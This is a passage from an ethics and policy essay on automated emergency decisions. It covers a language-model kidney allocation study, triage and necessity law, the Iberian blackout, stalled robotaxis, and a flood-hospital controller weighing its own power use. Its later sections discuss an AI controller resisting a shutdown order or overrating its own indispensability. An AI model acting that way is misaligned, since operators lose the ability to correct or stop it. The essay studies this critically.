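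Because SOFA is simple addition, the researchers could find the faulty item and remove it. Such an error would be harder to trace in a learned model. The study also shows that counting lives saved is not enough, because a score could save more patients overall than doctors' unaided judgement and still wrongly give one group lower priority.

### How language models allocate treatment

General-purpose language models bring a further problem, because they get no triage criterion unless a user or developer writes one. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested what 12 models do when left to choose. They ran seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. Each model read about two patients who needed the same kidney. One had no history of harming their own health. The other had drunk heavily, used drugs, smoked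 or eaten badly, and had either stopped or continued after the diagnosis. The model rated the second patient's responsibility on a five-point scale, then gave the kidney to one of the two or left the choice to chance. Each configuration ran in ten separate sessions per condition.

Models and people gave almost the same ratings of responsibility for the behaviour itself, with a mean of 4.43 for the models and 4.42 for the human participants in an earlier study. But most people gave the kidney to the patient who had not harmed their own health, while the models typically chose at random and rated allocation by behaviour as unfair. Extended reasoning brought the models' views on responsibility closer to people's but, if anything, made their allocations more random.

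Many triage rules also exclude blame, and a hospital might reasonably prefer the models' answer to the public's, so the difference should not be read as a defect in the models. But a model's stated view of a patient poorly predicts how it will allocate the resource, so a hospital would have to test the allocations directly. Hosseini and colleagues also found the models much less willing to call a patient "at fault" than "responsible" for going without a kidney, while people's answers did not change comparably with the wording. If a controller's ranking shifted with the wording of a nurse's message, it would lose the consistency that made it attractive.

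The study has limits as evidence about emergencies. The researchers asked each model to answer as a survey participant, and the model controlled nothing. Kidney allocation also allows far more time for a decision than a failing power supply does.

### Eggert's argument: harm without duties

The philosopher Linda Eggert argues that the ordinary moral rules about harming people would not apply to an AI even if it made fewer mistakes than any doctor, because those rules assume agents with rights and duties. A person may use force against an attacker because the person has a right not to be harmed and the attacker has a matching duty not to harm them. On the standard view, violating a right means breaching such a duty.

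Machines have no duties in the ordinary sense, so if an automated system kills an innocent person and nobody who built or ran it did anything wrong, no duty has been breached. The victim's rights then seem not to have been violated either, and the death is morally like a death by lightning.

Eggert finds that hard to accept, since it would weaken the victim's claim to redress, but the alternatives have problems too. Judith Thomson once defended the view that something can violate a right without being a moral agent. Critics answered that a falling boulder is under no moral constraint and so cannot break one. Designers could also program a machine to behave as if it had duties, but Eggert thinks it would still fall short of a moral agent, which recognises moral reasons, can weigh them in a situation no one prepared it for, and cares about getting the answer right.

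Machines may also need different rules from people. A person may usually refuse to die to save five strangers, but this doesn't mean a manufacturer may program a car to put its passenger first. The car has no life to lose, and a state that approves the program owes equal concern to everyone on the road. Similarly, terror may excuse a soldier who kills the wrong person, but a weapon never has an excuse. Eggert concludes that applying the human rules to machines would allow them to do too much.

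A stranger consequence of the argument is that people might be able to make a wrong act permissible by delegating it to a robot. Perhaps pushing the man off the footbridge is wrong partly because the pusher treats him as a tool. If a robot cannot treat anyone as a tool in that sense, the push might be permissible for the robot but forbidden to a human. Eggert suggests avoiding this by starting with the rights of potential victims. A ban on killing civilians protects them whether a human or a machine holds the weapon.

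One could reply that the people who install the controller have duties, and breach them by installing something that kills wrongly. Eggert accepts that people may be accountable, but notes that this doesn't tell them what to program. Her answer to the footbridge puzzle is more useful to the hospital, which can then ask what patients and staff may demand of any system that controls the building, instead of what a good engineer would do at the switch. The porters may demand that it not send the water to them. Neither dark ward can demand the only spare battery. It is much less clear whether a ward patient can demand to stay connected.

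Eggert treats a machine's lack of moral understanding as one reason against delegation, but thinks saving many more lives may outweigh it. She considers it perverse to prefer more deaths merely because someone could answer for them.

### Respect, legitimacy and the chance to object

The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, objects to delegation even where the machine's answer is correct. She draws on Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, the respect people are owed simply as moral agents. A doctor who decides to deny a patient life-saving treatment has to face what that means for the patient, but someone who only reports a system's output does not, so nobody bears the moral weight of the decision. Susienka adds that statistical systems judge a person by others who resemble them, when the person deserves a judgement about their own case.

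Putting a human supervisor over the machine may not help much. Susienka doubts that supervisors would often overrule it, because they would feel pressure to conform. She cites Karen Yeung's warning that such people become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for a system they only partly control.

The best reply is that respect can also require speed. Waiting for a person to decide would hardly respect the ten patients whose breathing machines have stopped, because they would suffocate in the meantime. People can also take responsibility for the decision when they adopt the rule and when they speak to the families afterward. Susienka's examples are judges and doctors, and she separates them from automated cars and weapons, where time is often too short for a person to take back control. She also allows that AI may sometimes be the best option available. Her objection therefore has little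 force against a one-second rescue. It has much more against the six-hour cut-off, because a doctor has time to visit the ward and tell the patients what will happen, and a rule adopted months earlier was not a decision about these particular patients.

Legitimacy concerns who may choose the criterion. A hospital that installed one of the models in the kidney study would tend to allocate kidneys by chance unless it gave the model other instructions. Nobody at the hospital would have chosen that method, and the supplier's next version might behave differently. Judging by the study's human participants, most of the public would have chosen another method. Defenders of delegation can answer that the usual alternative is no more democratic, because a tired doctor applies a private, unwritten sense of who deserves to live. A published rule that the hospital's board adopts after consulting clinicians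 and patients has a better claim to authority than either the model's default or the doctor's judgment. But this argument supports using a machine only to the extent that the machine follows the rule.

People harmed by a decision should also be able to demand reasons and get it changed. In triage, an appeal that succeeds the next day doesn't help a patient who died overnight. Supporters of automation can point out that bedside decisions have the same problem, and that a controller can keep an exact record of its readings and switching times. Patients' groups can challenge the rule before any flood, and a nurse can object during one. That is a fair answer if the nurse's objection keeps the power on long enough for a doctor to review the decision. If the controller only logs the objection and cuts the power anyway, the patient has had no chance to contest the decision.

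### Necessity in American, English and German law

Lawyers have argued for much longer than engineers about sacrificing some lives to save others. They have mostly treated it as a question of necessity, a defence that may excuse or justify a harmful act done to prevent a greater harm.

The leading English case began in 1884, when the yacht *Mignonette* sank and left four men in an open boat in the South Atlantic with almost no food. On the twentieth day Tom Dudley, with Edwin Stephens's agreement, killed the cabin boy, Richard Parker, who was seventeen and already very ill. They and the fourth man ate the body, and a ship rescued them four days later. The jury found that the men would probably have died without eating the boy, and that he would probably have died before them. In *R v Dudley and Stephens* the judges nevertheless held that necessity did not justify the killing. Lord Coleridge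 objected that a person who benefits from a killing should not be the one to decide whether it was necessary, and asked how anyone could measure one life against another. The court sentenced the two men to death, but the Crown reduced the sentence to six months in prison.

American reformers took another view in the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state laws. Section 3.02 justifies conduct that the actor believes necessary to avoid a harm greater than the one the offence is meant to prevent, and it does not exclude killing. The drafters' commentary gives the example of someone who breaches a dike to save a town, knowing that the water will drown the people on a farm, and treats the net saving of lives as a justification. This example is very close to the hospital's diverted water. But the code has force only where a state adopts it, and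 Kentucky's version, for example, excludes intentional homicide.

German law separates justification from excuse. Section 34 of the Criminal Code justifies an act if the interest it protects substantially outweighs the interest it harms. On the prevailing view, Section 34 never justifies killing an innocent person, since no number of lives outweighs one. Section 35 excuses someone who breaks the law to save their own life or the life of a relative or someone else close to them. The act remains unlawful, and the excuse would rarely help an engineer protecting strangers.

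A German doctor with two patients and one machine is in a better legal position. The doctor has a duty to treat each patient but cannot treat both, so choosing either is lawful. Many German lawyers do not extend this reasoning to taking the machine from a patient already using it, because the duty to rescue one patient then conflicts with the duty not to kill the other. This legal distinction matches the moral one between dividing resources and withdrawing them.

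### The German rulings on weighing lives

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that allowed its armed forces to shoot down a hijacked aircraft about to be used as a weapon. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the provision down in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006). The court reasoned that the passengers and crew can't escape, and that a state treats them as "mere objects" if it kills them to rescue others. It rejected the argument that they could be killed because they would die soon anyway, since dignity doesn't depend on how long a person has left to live. It also said the idea that passengers consent to the risk by boarding was a preposterous fiction.

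The court also gave a practical reason, citing a pilots' association's warning that officials on the ground would have only vague information and might order the shot too early. A controller would have the same difficulty if it had to decide from a few water sensors whether the battery was about to flood.

Shooting down an aircraft that carried nobody, or only the attackers, would not have violated human dignity, but the court struck down the whole provision because the federal legislature lacked the power to pass it. The court expressly left open how criminal law should treat an official who ordered a shoot-down without legal authority.

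In 2017 a German government ethics commission on automated cars concluded that nobody could program genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another, in a way beyond ethical dispute. It prohibited distinguishing between people by personal features such as age or sex, and offsetting victims against one another. It accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, provided that the people who create the traffic risk do not sacrifice those who are not involved. The 2021 amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act requires a driverless car's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority and, if danger to human lives is unavoidable, not to weight them by personal characteristics. The amendment does not settle whether the car may swerve towards one person to avoid five.

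The constitutional court ruled again on choices between lives in December 2021, after people with disabilities complained that nothing protected them if intensive care beds ran short during the pandemic. It ordered the legislature to act. According to its press release, human dignity prohibits weighing life against life, but the legislature may still set criteria for allocating scarce treatment. Doctors must consider only how likely a patient is to survive the present illness in the short term, and they make the final medical judgement.

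The resulting law made short-term survival the only criterion and ruled out disability, age and frailty. It also barred staff from taking an intensive care place away from one patient to give it to another, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025). Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care generally had to examine the patients independently and agree on each allocation. The law applied only where a communicable disease had at least partly caused the shortage, so it would not have covered a shortage caused by a flood alone.

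Fourteen specialists in emergency and intensive care medicine challenged the law, and in an order published in November 2025 the court declared it void. The reason was again competence, since the power to regulate triage belongs to Germany's states. The Deutscher Behindertenrat, a national disability council, stresses that the court did not find the ban on withdrawal wrong in substance. For now, doctors decide at their own discretion and risk prosecution if they fall below professional standards, according to the law firm Heuking's *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025).

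In June 2026 Germany's state health ministers agreed that a triage law was needed. Their resolution, in the Gesundheitsministerkonferenz's *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift 99. GMK* (2026), commissions a legal opinion on whether the states can pass it or the federation must. If Germany's governments were still unsure who could write a triage rule, a software supplier should not set one through a default setting.

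### Can a rule written in advance rely on necessity?

Necessity is a defence for people facing a particular danger, as Dudley was in the boat. The person who writes the controller's rules does so months before the flood and has options that nobody has on the night, such as buying a larger battery or moving it upstairs. The Model Penal Code reflects this difference. Someone who recklessly or negligently brought about the emergency cannot use necessity as a defence to a charge for which recklessness or negligence is enough.

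The defence also depends on what the actor believed, and the controller has no relevant beliefs. The defence would have to protect the people who installed the rule, because they believed the act would be necessary whenever certain readings occurred. That belief is only as reliable as the readings are at indicating a real emergency. In Germany, the 2006 ruling adds a more basic obstacle, at least for public authorities. The court condemned advance permission to kill but did not rule on decisions to kill made on the spot. A program that diverts water onto whoever is in the corridor looks much more like advance permission.

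But there is a good argument for the rule. When the engineers write it, nobody knows who will be on which ward. If it saves ten patients for every two it kills, it lowers the risk of dying for everyone who might one day enter the hospital, so all of them would have reason to accept it. The German ethics commission seems to tolerate programming that reduces injuries for a similar reason.

This works only if the risk is spread evenly. A hospital tends to use the same wards for frail and elderly patients year after year. If those wards are always the first to lose power, the rule selects the same group each time, even though the order is based on wiring rather than age.

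English judges have approved a killing in advance at least once. In 2000 the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, although the operation would certainly kill the weaker girl, because otherwise both would die within months. One of the judges, Lord Justice Brooke, relied on necessity. But the court approved one operation, based on medical evidence about two identified children, and did not issue a rule for a machine to apply to patients not yet identified.

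Grid operators do not rely on the defence of necessity, because regulations authorise load shedding in advance, even though people might die as a result. The law can tolerate this because the relay cuts power to everyone on a circuit rather than to chosen individuals, and because people can prepare for power cuts, which happen for many reasons. A hospital that wants its controller to cut off wards should seek the same kind of authority, in a statute or a published plan that a regulator has approved. Necessity is a poor substitute, since a court would rule on it only after somebody had died.

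### What the hospital may leave to its controller

The controller may carry out a rescue without approval if it harms no one else. The case for speed is strongest here, such a rescue violates no one's rights, and requiring approval would mainly cause avoidable deaths. The hospital should cap the power available for these rescues, so that many small ones don't drain power from the wards unnoticed.

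How to divide scarce resources is more open to disagreement. A doctor should choose which ward without power gets the spare battery, if a doctor can do so in time. Otherwise, the controller may apply a criterion that accountable people have chosen and published. Others must also have checked it for errors across groups of patients, as Ashana and colleagues did for SOFA. A language model should not supply the criterion. Random choice is defensible when the two wards have equal need, but only if the hospital has decided to use it.

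The arguments favour leaving withdrawal to a human wherever there is time. In this flood there is time, because the battery still holds 640 kWh after three hours with everything running. The controller could then raise an alarm and call a doctor to examine the ward patients and move those who cannot breathe without power. It would cut the circuits at the threshold only if nobody had responded. Some patients might still die, but a controller that could never disconnect the wards would put intensive care at risk as well. A total ban on withdrawal, like the one in the former German law, protects people from being judged and discarded. It also keeps a patient with almost no chance of survival on a machine while someone with a good chance dies waiting for it.

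The hospital should not let the controller sacrifice anyone. The Model Penal Code might justify a person who diverted the water, and a German court might excuse them. But neither possibility is a reason to program a machine to do the same, because it would rely on uncertain sensor readings and turn a desperate exception into standing policy. Under this rule, the battery will flood some night, and more people will die than the two porters the controller would have sacrificed. An automated car that can no longer avoid hitting someone is different, because every available path, including braking in a straight line, puts somebody at risk, so its designers have to choose some rule.

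The rules for overriding people differ for patients and staff. The controller may not treat a competent patient who has refused, however many hours of life treatment could add. An automatic rescue of an unconscious pilot overrides nobody, because being unable to respond is not the same as refusing. When an engineer gives an order that seems likely to kill, the controller may warn the engineer and ask for confirmation if the delay is harmless, but it should not be able to lock the engineer out. Pilots must follow the collision-avoidance system TCAS over an air traffic controller's order because two aircraft have to coordinate. A hospital controller that only calculates that its own choice is better has no such justification, so the engineer must still be able to throw the switch by hand.

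## When may a machine protect itself at people's expense?

Switching off the hospital's controller would give the wards another two hours of power. An engineer who can do this by hand still has to decide whether to do it. Whether the controller may keep that power for itself depends on what purpose keeping it running would serve.

One purpose of self-protection is to save the equipment. If the controller's cooling fails, a sensor shuts it down before the processors burn out, regardless of what patients need at that moment. Another purpose is to keep helping patients, which is called instrumental self-protection. In principle, a system could also protect itself for its own sake, with survival as its final aim.

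Protecting equipment often means stopping, so it is fairly easy to recognise. It is harder to tell whether a controller stays on for the patients' sake or its own, because it draws the same 10 kW either way. Suppose the patients no longer need the controller because electricians have arrived by boat and can do all the switching perfectly. A controller that stays on only for the patients' benefit should then let the staff turn it off. If it keeps its 10 kW anyway, the patients' needs don't explain why. That still wouldn't prove that the system values itself, since a programmer may have reserved the power years ago and forgotten about it.

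An AI system could be justified in harming people to protect itself for its own sake only if it had interests that counted morally and those interests outweighed the interests of the people harmed. Whether a system has such interests is a separate question. A system can also protect itself to save equipment or to keep running so that it can help people. These are ordinary engineering aims, but pursuing either can lead to deaths.

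### Machines that run until they fail

Engineers protect equipment partly because broken equipment is dangerous. An overheated motor can start a fire, and a failing transformer can explode. They also protect it because people will still need it the next day, and a large grid transformer can take more than a year to replace.

American rules for fire pumps put pumping water ahead of protecting the motor or engine. An ordinary electric motor has a relay that disconnects it when it draws too much current for too long. The National Electrical Code forbids automatic overload protection on the circuit that powers a fire pump, so an overloaded motor keeps pumping until it burns out. A breaker still cuts the power if there is a short circuit or if the motor has seized and can't pump. Under NFPA 20, the American standard for fire pumps, a diesel engine that overheats or loses oil pressure during a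 fire sets off an alarm but keeps running. It does shut down if it runs dangerously fast, because it could fly apart.

Running a fire pump until its motor burns out makes sense because even forty minutes of water can help save the building, and an intact pump is useless if the building burns down. A hospital's standby generator, however, normally shuts down when it overheats or loses oil pressure, under NFPA 110, the American standard for emergency power. A power cut can last for days, and a mechanic can often restart an overheated engine but not a seized one. That reason is weaker when another source of power is only half an hour away, and the hospital might then prefer to keep the generator running even if that ruins it.

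Emergency vehicles have an exception too. Modern diesel engines have a filter that traps soot, and many also need a fluid that cleans the exhaust. If the filter clogs or the fluid runs out, the engine's electronics may cut its power, in some cases until the vehicle can only crawl. In 2012 the US Environmental Protection Agency changed its rules to let manufacturers build ambulances and fire engines without these power cuts. Some of the cuts protect the filter and the engine, while others make the driver refill the fluid, so this is only partly a case of a machine protecting itself. But the exception reflects the same kind of judgement as the fire pump rules. The agency accepted some extra pollution, and perhaps a damaged filter, so that an ambulance would not lose power on the way to a patient.

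These rules work because someone compared, before the emergency, the consequences of stopping the machine with the consequences of letting it be ruined. On a power grid, thousands of owners make that comparison separately, and each mostly considers their own equipment.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), the outage affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. Press reports linked several deaths to the blackout, including those of a couple and their son in Galicia who were poisoned by fumes from a domestic generator.

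The cause was excessive voltage. An alternating-current grid carries reactive power, which does no useful work but affects the voltage. If equipment on the grid absorbs too little of it, the voltage rises. Excessive voltage can destroy insulation, so relays disconnect generators and transformers when the voltage passes a set level. Because many Spanish power stations were absorbing reactive power, each one that disconnected raised the voltage for its neighbours and made them more likely to disconnect.

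The trouble began about half an hour earlier, when power on the European grid twice started to swing back and forth. Operators calmed the swings by cutting exports to France and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage in Spain. Then, from 12:32, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts (MW). Most of these plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, so they absorbed less of that too.

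The disconnections that followed appear in *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation of the official findings by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The table's voltages come from several accounts of the event. The network's nominal voltage was 400 kilovolts (kV), and Spanish rules required plants to stay connected up to at least 435 kV.

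| Time | What disconnected | Generation lost | Voltage where the plants met the 400 kV grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer serving wind and solar plants near Granada | 355 MW | 417.9 kV |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz | 727 MW | Apparently within limits, from indirect data |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces | 928 MW | Within limits at some plants, unknown at others |
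| After 12:33:18 | Plants across Spain and Portugal | Nearly all the rest | Above 435 kV in places, and eventually above 480 kV at one substation |

The trip near Granada came too early under the rules. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) cites the final report's figure of 417.9 kV for the grid voltage and notes that the plants were also absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power. The grid lost that absorption at once, and the voltage there then rose to 424 kV, according to the Spanish grid operator's own analysis, Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025). But the relay measured voltage on the plants' side of the transformer. Red Eléctrica infers that the voltage on that side really was too high, because the transformer had not yet adjusted to the rising grid voltage. If so, the relay protected its equipment from a real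 overvoltage but disconnected plants that the grid was entitled to rely on.

The panel found that other trips were premature. At least ten disconnections did not comply with the requirements, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026). Red Eléctrica, which has an interest in blaming the generators, counts at least nine in its press release on the report (2026). Some owners had set their relays below the legal limits, and some relays acted without the short delay that would have let a brief peak pass. Texas RE's *Iberian Peninsula Blackout Report* notes that some units cut their output although they could safely have stayed connected.

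Most of the early trips are impossible to classify with confidence. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) recounts that the panel could not establish why they happened, and that owners of the plants blamed a lack of fault records. The later trips are easier to defend because relays that disconnected their equipment after the voltage had passed the limits were doing what engineers had installed them to do. According to Strategic Energy Europe, the Spanish minister Sara Aagesen similarly distinguished disconnections that came before the regulatory limits were reached from automatic ones due to "self-protection mechanisms".

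The rules gave owners conflicting guidance. Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, notes in its *INFORME DE RECOMENDACIONES Y MEDIDAS PROPUESTAS A RAÍZ DEL INCIDENTE ELÉCTRICO* (2026) that newer plants had to tolerate 435 kV indefinitely, while the insulation standard for such equipment sets 420 kV as the permanent maximum. It also suspects that some older plants could not meet the requirements. An owner could reasonably worry about running at 435 kV for years, but the same standard allows temporary overvoltages of up to an hour, so that worry is a poor reason to disconnect within a second.

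Early trips by automatic protections were only part of the cause. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, treats disconnections from overvoltage as symptoms of poor voltage control across the system. The official panel also blamed voltage control, among many other factors. Several conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Equipment that could have absorbed more was available, but operators had to connect it by hand and ran out of time.

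Load shedding then worked as planned but may have made things worse, because disconnecting customers also raises the voltage, which was already too high.

A relay compares a voltage with a number and opens a switch, so none of this shows a machine valuing itself. But the blackout does show that protecting each piece of equipment separately can be a bad way to protect people. Each trip looked sensible from inside the plant, where the relay measured only its own voltage, but together the trips left millions of people without power. The relays also did some good, because if the overvoltage had destroyed large transformers, Spain could hardly have restored its transmission network by four the next morning.

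### Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Robotaxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes with their hazard lights flashing. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that three of them directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

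A robotaxi is designed to stop when it detects a fault or cannot determine what to do. This fail-safe state protects the car from a collision, but above all it protects the passengers and anyone in the road. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that a Waymo car contacts a remote team when it cannot determine how to proceed. The staff do not drive the car, but they can recommend the safest action, and the car normally then continues.

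Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that day they successfully crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark lights. But they sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation first. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, the company said a "concentrated spike" in these requests caused delays. Experts who spoke to the press also suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Both explanations could be true. Either way, asking a person was a sensible precaution for a few cars at different times, but it failed when much of the fleet needed an answer at once.

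The number of cars involved is uncertain. SFCTA puts it at over 1,500, but Axios had put Waymo's whole San Francisco fleet at about 1,000. Waymo had just over 2,500 vehicles across five metropolitan areas, so 1,500 would have been well over half of them. Most likely, SFCTA's figure counts stoppages and some cars stalled more than once, although Axios's round number may also have been too low. Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic. SFCTA's count of vehicle retrievals is more precise. Somebody had to fetch a car at least 63 times, and emergency services moved one at least twice.

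These cars stopped because they were waiting for an answer, not because they preferred their own safety to that of the ambulance's patient. Nothing in the accounts suggests that they weighed the delay to the ambulance against anything. They lacked a way to detect that stopping had become the dangerous option and to do something else.

A self-driving car should not always clear the road in an emergency. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She would have been much safer if it had stayed put. Designers cannot choose one fail-safe state that suits every emergency, but they can give the car more than one, such as moving to the kerb after checking that nobody is underneath. They can also let ambulance crews move the car without waiting for the company.

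### When should the hospital's controller stay on?

Unlike the relays and robotaxis, which harmed people by disconnecting or stopping, the hospital's controller might harm people by staying on. The only justification for keeping it on is that patients need it.

Suppose intensive care has twelve patients, all of whom would die if their supply failed. Staff who switch the circuits by hand might open the wrong one or react too slowly, so the supply is more likely to fail without the controller. Multiplying the added risk by twelve gives the number of lives that the controller saves on average. Its own consumption also costs lives, because the wards go dark two hours earlier. The controller should stay on if:

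12 × (risk of failure without it − risk of failure with it) > expected ward deaths from its power use

Assume those two hours cause 0.5 deaths on average. If the risk of failure is 12% without the controller and 2% with it, the controller saves 12 × 0.10 = 1.2 lives. That is more than 0.5, so the controller should stay on. If the hospital has trained its staff to run the panel by hand, and this cuts the risk without the controller from 12% to 4%, the controller saves only 12 × 0.02 = 0.24 lives and should switch off.

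| | Untrained staff | Trained staff |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of failure without the controller | 12% | 4% |
| Risk of failure with the controller | 2% | 2% |
| Intensive care lives saved by staying on | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Ward deaths caused by staying on | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Better choice | Stay on | Switch off |

The two columns describe the same controller and the same flood, and differ only in training. A hospital that never practises manual switching makes its controller indispensable, and a supplier can do the same by leaving out a usable manual panel. During the flood, the controller may be justified in staying on because nobody else can do its work, but that doesn't justify the people who let it become indispensable.

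Preparation can also strengthen the case for keeping the controller on. If staff move the ward patients who depend on electricity before the power goes off, the two hours without power might cause 0.1 deaths instead of 0.5. A benefit of 0.24 would then be enough to justify this, even with trained staff.

A reduced mode may be better than leaving the controller fully on or turning it off. For example, such a mode might draw 3 kW instead of 10, with a 3% risk of failure. It would use 30 kWh in ten hours, so the wards would lose 36 minutes of power instead of two hours. If deaths rise in proportion to the time lost, that would cause 0.15 deaths. With untrained staff, the reduced mode would save 12 × 0.09 = 1.08 lives, for a net gain of 0.93, compared with 0.7 for full operation. A controller that protects itself for the patients' sake should therefore use the adequate form of protection that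 takes the least power from the wards, and someone has to build that mode before the flood.

Intensive care patients get the benefit while ward patients bear the risk, and adding up deaths does not show that the hospital may impose that risk. Whatever justifies giving intensive care priority must also justify the risk to the ward patients, since the controller's 10 kW is in effect part of what intensive care consumes. The hospital still has a duty to examine and move the ward patients while there is time.

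### Who should estimate the risks?

If the controller estimates its own importance, a small error can lead to the wrong decision. With the figures above, staying on is worth it only if the risk without the controller is more than about 6.2%, which is 4.2 percentage points above the risk with it. Suppose the staff are trained and the true risk without the controller is 4%. An estimate of 7% would be only three points too high, but it would keep the controller on when it should be off.

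We can expect such errors without assuming that the controller wants to survive. It has usually been running, so its data contain few examples of staff managing without it. If it stays on, nobody finds out whether they would have coped, so the mistake never gets corrected. A system that can make plans might have other reasons to overrate itself, and researchers have tested this in AI agents. A controller may not benefit from staying on in any morally important sense, but its estimate of its own usefulness deserves the suspicion that Lord Coleridge had of Dudley's judgement in the boat.

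People would find the risk hard to estimate too. To be 95% confident that manual switching fails less than 6.2% of the time, a hospital would need 48 realistic drills in a row without a failure. Few hospitals could manage that, but a hospital could still practise with the controller off a few times a year, examine the near misses, and combine its results with records from other hospitals. An engineer who did not work for the supplier could then set a provisional rule, and a doctor could check the assumed number of ward deaths. During the emergency, the controller should report what it detects, such as a jammed breaker or an unexpected load, and leave the duty engineer to decide whether the rule still fits.

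### Health workers, rescuers and captains

People in emergencies sometimes protect themselves first, and they may have ethical reasons or training to do so. In 2020 Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that COVID-19 tests, protective equipment, intensive care beds and vaccines should go first to front-line health workers and to people who keep critical infrastructure running. Their reason was that other patients depend on these workers, particularly when their training makes them hard to replace. They stressed that the workers are not worth more than anyone else. The case for protecting the controller is very similar and has the same weakness, because training more people makes each one easier to replace.

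The case for protecting the controller also depends on timing. New York State's 2015 ventilator guidelines rejected priority for health workers, partly because someone ill enough to need a ventilator might not recover in time to help. The argument for priority is much stronger for vaccines and masks, which keep nurses at work. The controller should likewise get power only while it has useful work to do. Once the wards have lost power, it has fewer circuits to manage, and the case for powering it probably weakens. But the last hours could also be the most delicate, because almost no energy is left to cover a mistake.

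Another reason some people give for prioritizing health workers is that they accepted danger for the public and the public owes them something in return. This argument does not apply to a controller, because it took no such risk.

First-aid courses teach rescuers to check that a scene is safe before they approach. A rescuer who collapses becomes another casualty and takes help away from the first. In 1986 the American workplace safety institute NIOSH estimated that more than 60% of the people who died in confined spaces such as tanks and sewers were would-be rescuers. The rule also exists because rescuers' lives matter and nobody may simply order them to die.

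Only the practical half of that reasoning applies to machines. A robot that breaks down in a gas-filled tank is not a casualty, which is why police send robots to handle bombs. It would make no sense to let a robot wait outside the tank to protect itself, unless it was the only one and other people would soon need it. A broken robot can still get in the way, as the stalled robotaxis did, and in such cases protecting it may also protect the next patient.

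A ship's captain is the most useful comparison for the controller, since both run systems that other people's lives depend on. Captains are expected to put their passengers' safety before their own. Francesco Schettino's sentence for the *Costa Concordia* wreck included one year for abandoning ship while passengers were still aboard. In *Dudley and Stephens*, Lord Coleridge gave the captain's duty as an example of one that can require people to sacrifice their own lives rather than save them.

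A captain's duty is to get everyone off the ship, not to die with it. A captain may therefore be right to take the only working radio and a place on the dry side of the bridge, if they can direct the evacuation from there. But being hard to replace on future voyages does not entitle the captain to the last place in a lifeboat. The hospital could apply the same distinction. Its controller may use power to get tonight's patients through the flood, but not because the controller would be expensive to replace or useful to next year's patients. This differs from the case of a trained nurse, who may claim a vaccine partly for the sake of future patients, because the controller would be taking power from a ward where somebody is using it to breathe.

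### Asimov's Third Law

The best-known rule about machines protecting themselves comes from fiction. In his story "Runaround" (1942), Isaac Asimov set out three laws for robots. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that first law. The third law requires it to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the first two.

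The story is partly about the Third Law going wrong. Two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to repair the equipment that protects them from the sun. The selenium is in a place dangerous to robots. Speedy was expensive, so its makers had strengthened its tendency to protect itself, and the man who sent it had given the order casually. Speedy retreats when the danger becomes too great, then turns back to follow the order, and ends up circling the selenium while the men's time runs out. One of them finally walks out into the heat, risking his life, and the law against letting humans come to harm makes Speedy rescue him.

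Speedy had not understood that the men would die without the selenium. The makers' decision to protect an expensive machine became dangerous only because the robot lacked this information. Something similar happened with real equipment in Spain, where relays had no information about the rest of the grid and some owners had set them to be too sensitive.

Asimov later compared his laws to the requirements for any good tool. A tool should be safe to use, do its job, and stay intact unless its job or someone's safety requires its destruction. Read this way, the Third Law is about protecting equipment, and the fire pump meets it. This reading does not require a robot's existence to be valuable for the robot's sake.

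In the flooded hospital, the Third Law cannot settle whether the system should stay on, because it applies only when human lives and orders leave the question open. The First Law forbids both choices, since staying on lets ward patients come to harm and switching off exposes intensive care patients to more risk, and it offers no way to compare 1.2 lives with 0.5.

Putting self-protection last also does not guarantee that people can switch the machine off. Suppose the duty engineer orders the controller to shut down, and the controller calculates that this would put the intensive care patients in greater danger. Asimov's laws rank preventing harm to humans above obeying orders, so the controller must refuse. The First Law would require it to keep itself running for the patients' safety, despite the low rank of the Third Law, which covers self-protection. Even a system with no goal of preserving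 itself could resist its operators in this way.

The hospital should therefore let the engineer's order to switch off override the controller's estimate of how many lives it is saving. This can lose lives. With untrained staff, an engineer who wrongly turns the controller off loses 0.7 lives on average, while with trained staff a controller that wrongly stays on loses only 0.26. But those figures assume that the controller works as expected, with a 2% risk of failure, so they aren't enough to show that the controller is safer to trust. The switch matters most when that assumption is false, and a faulty controller may detect the error later than anyone else.

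## Do AI agents put their own continuation before human safety?

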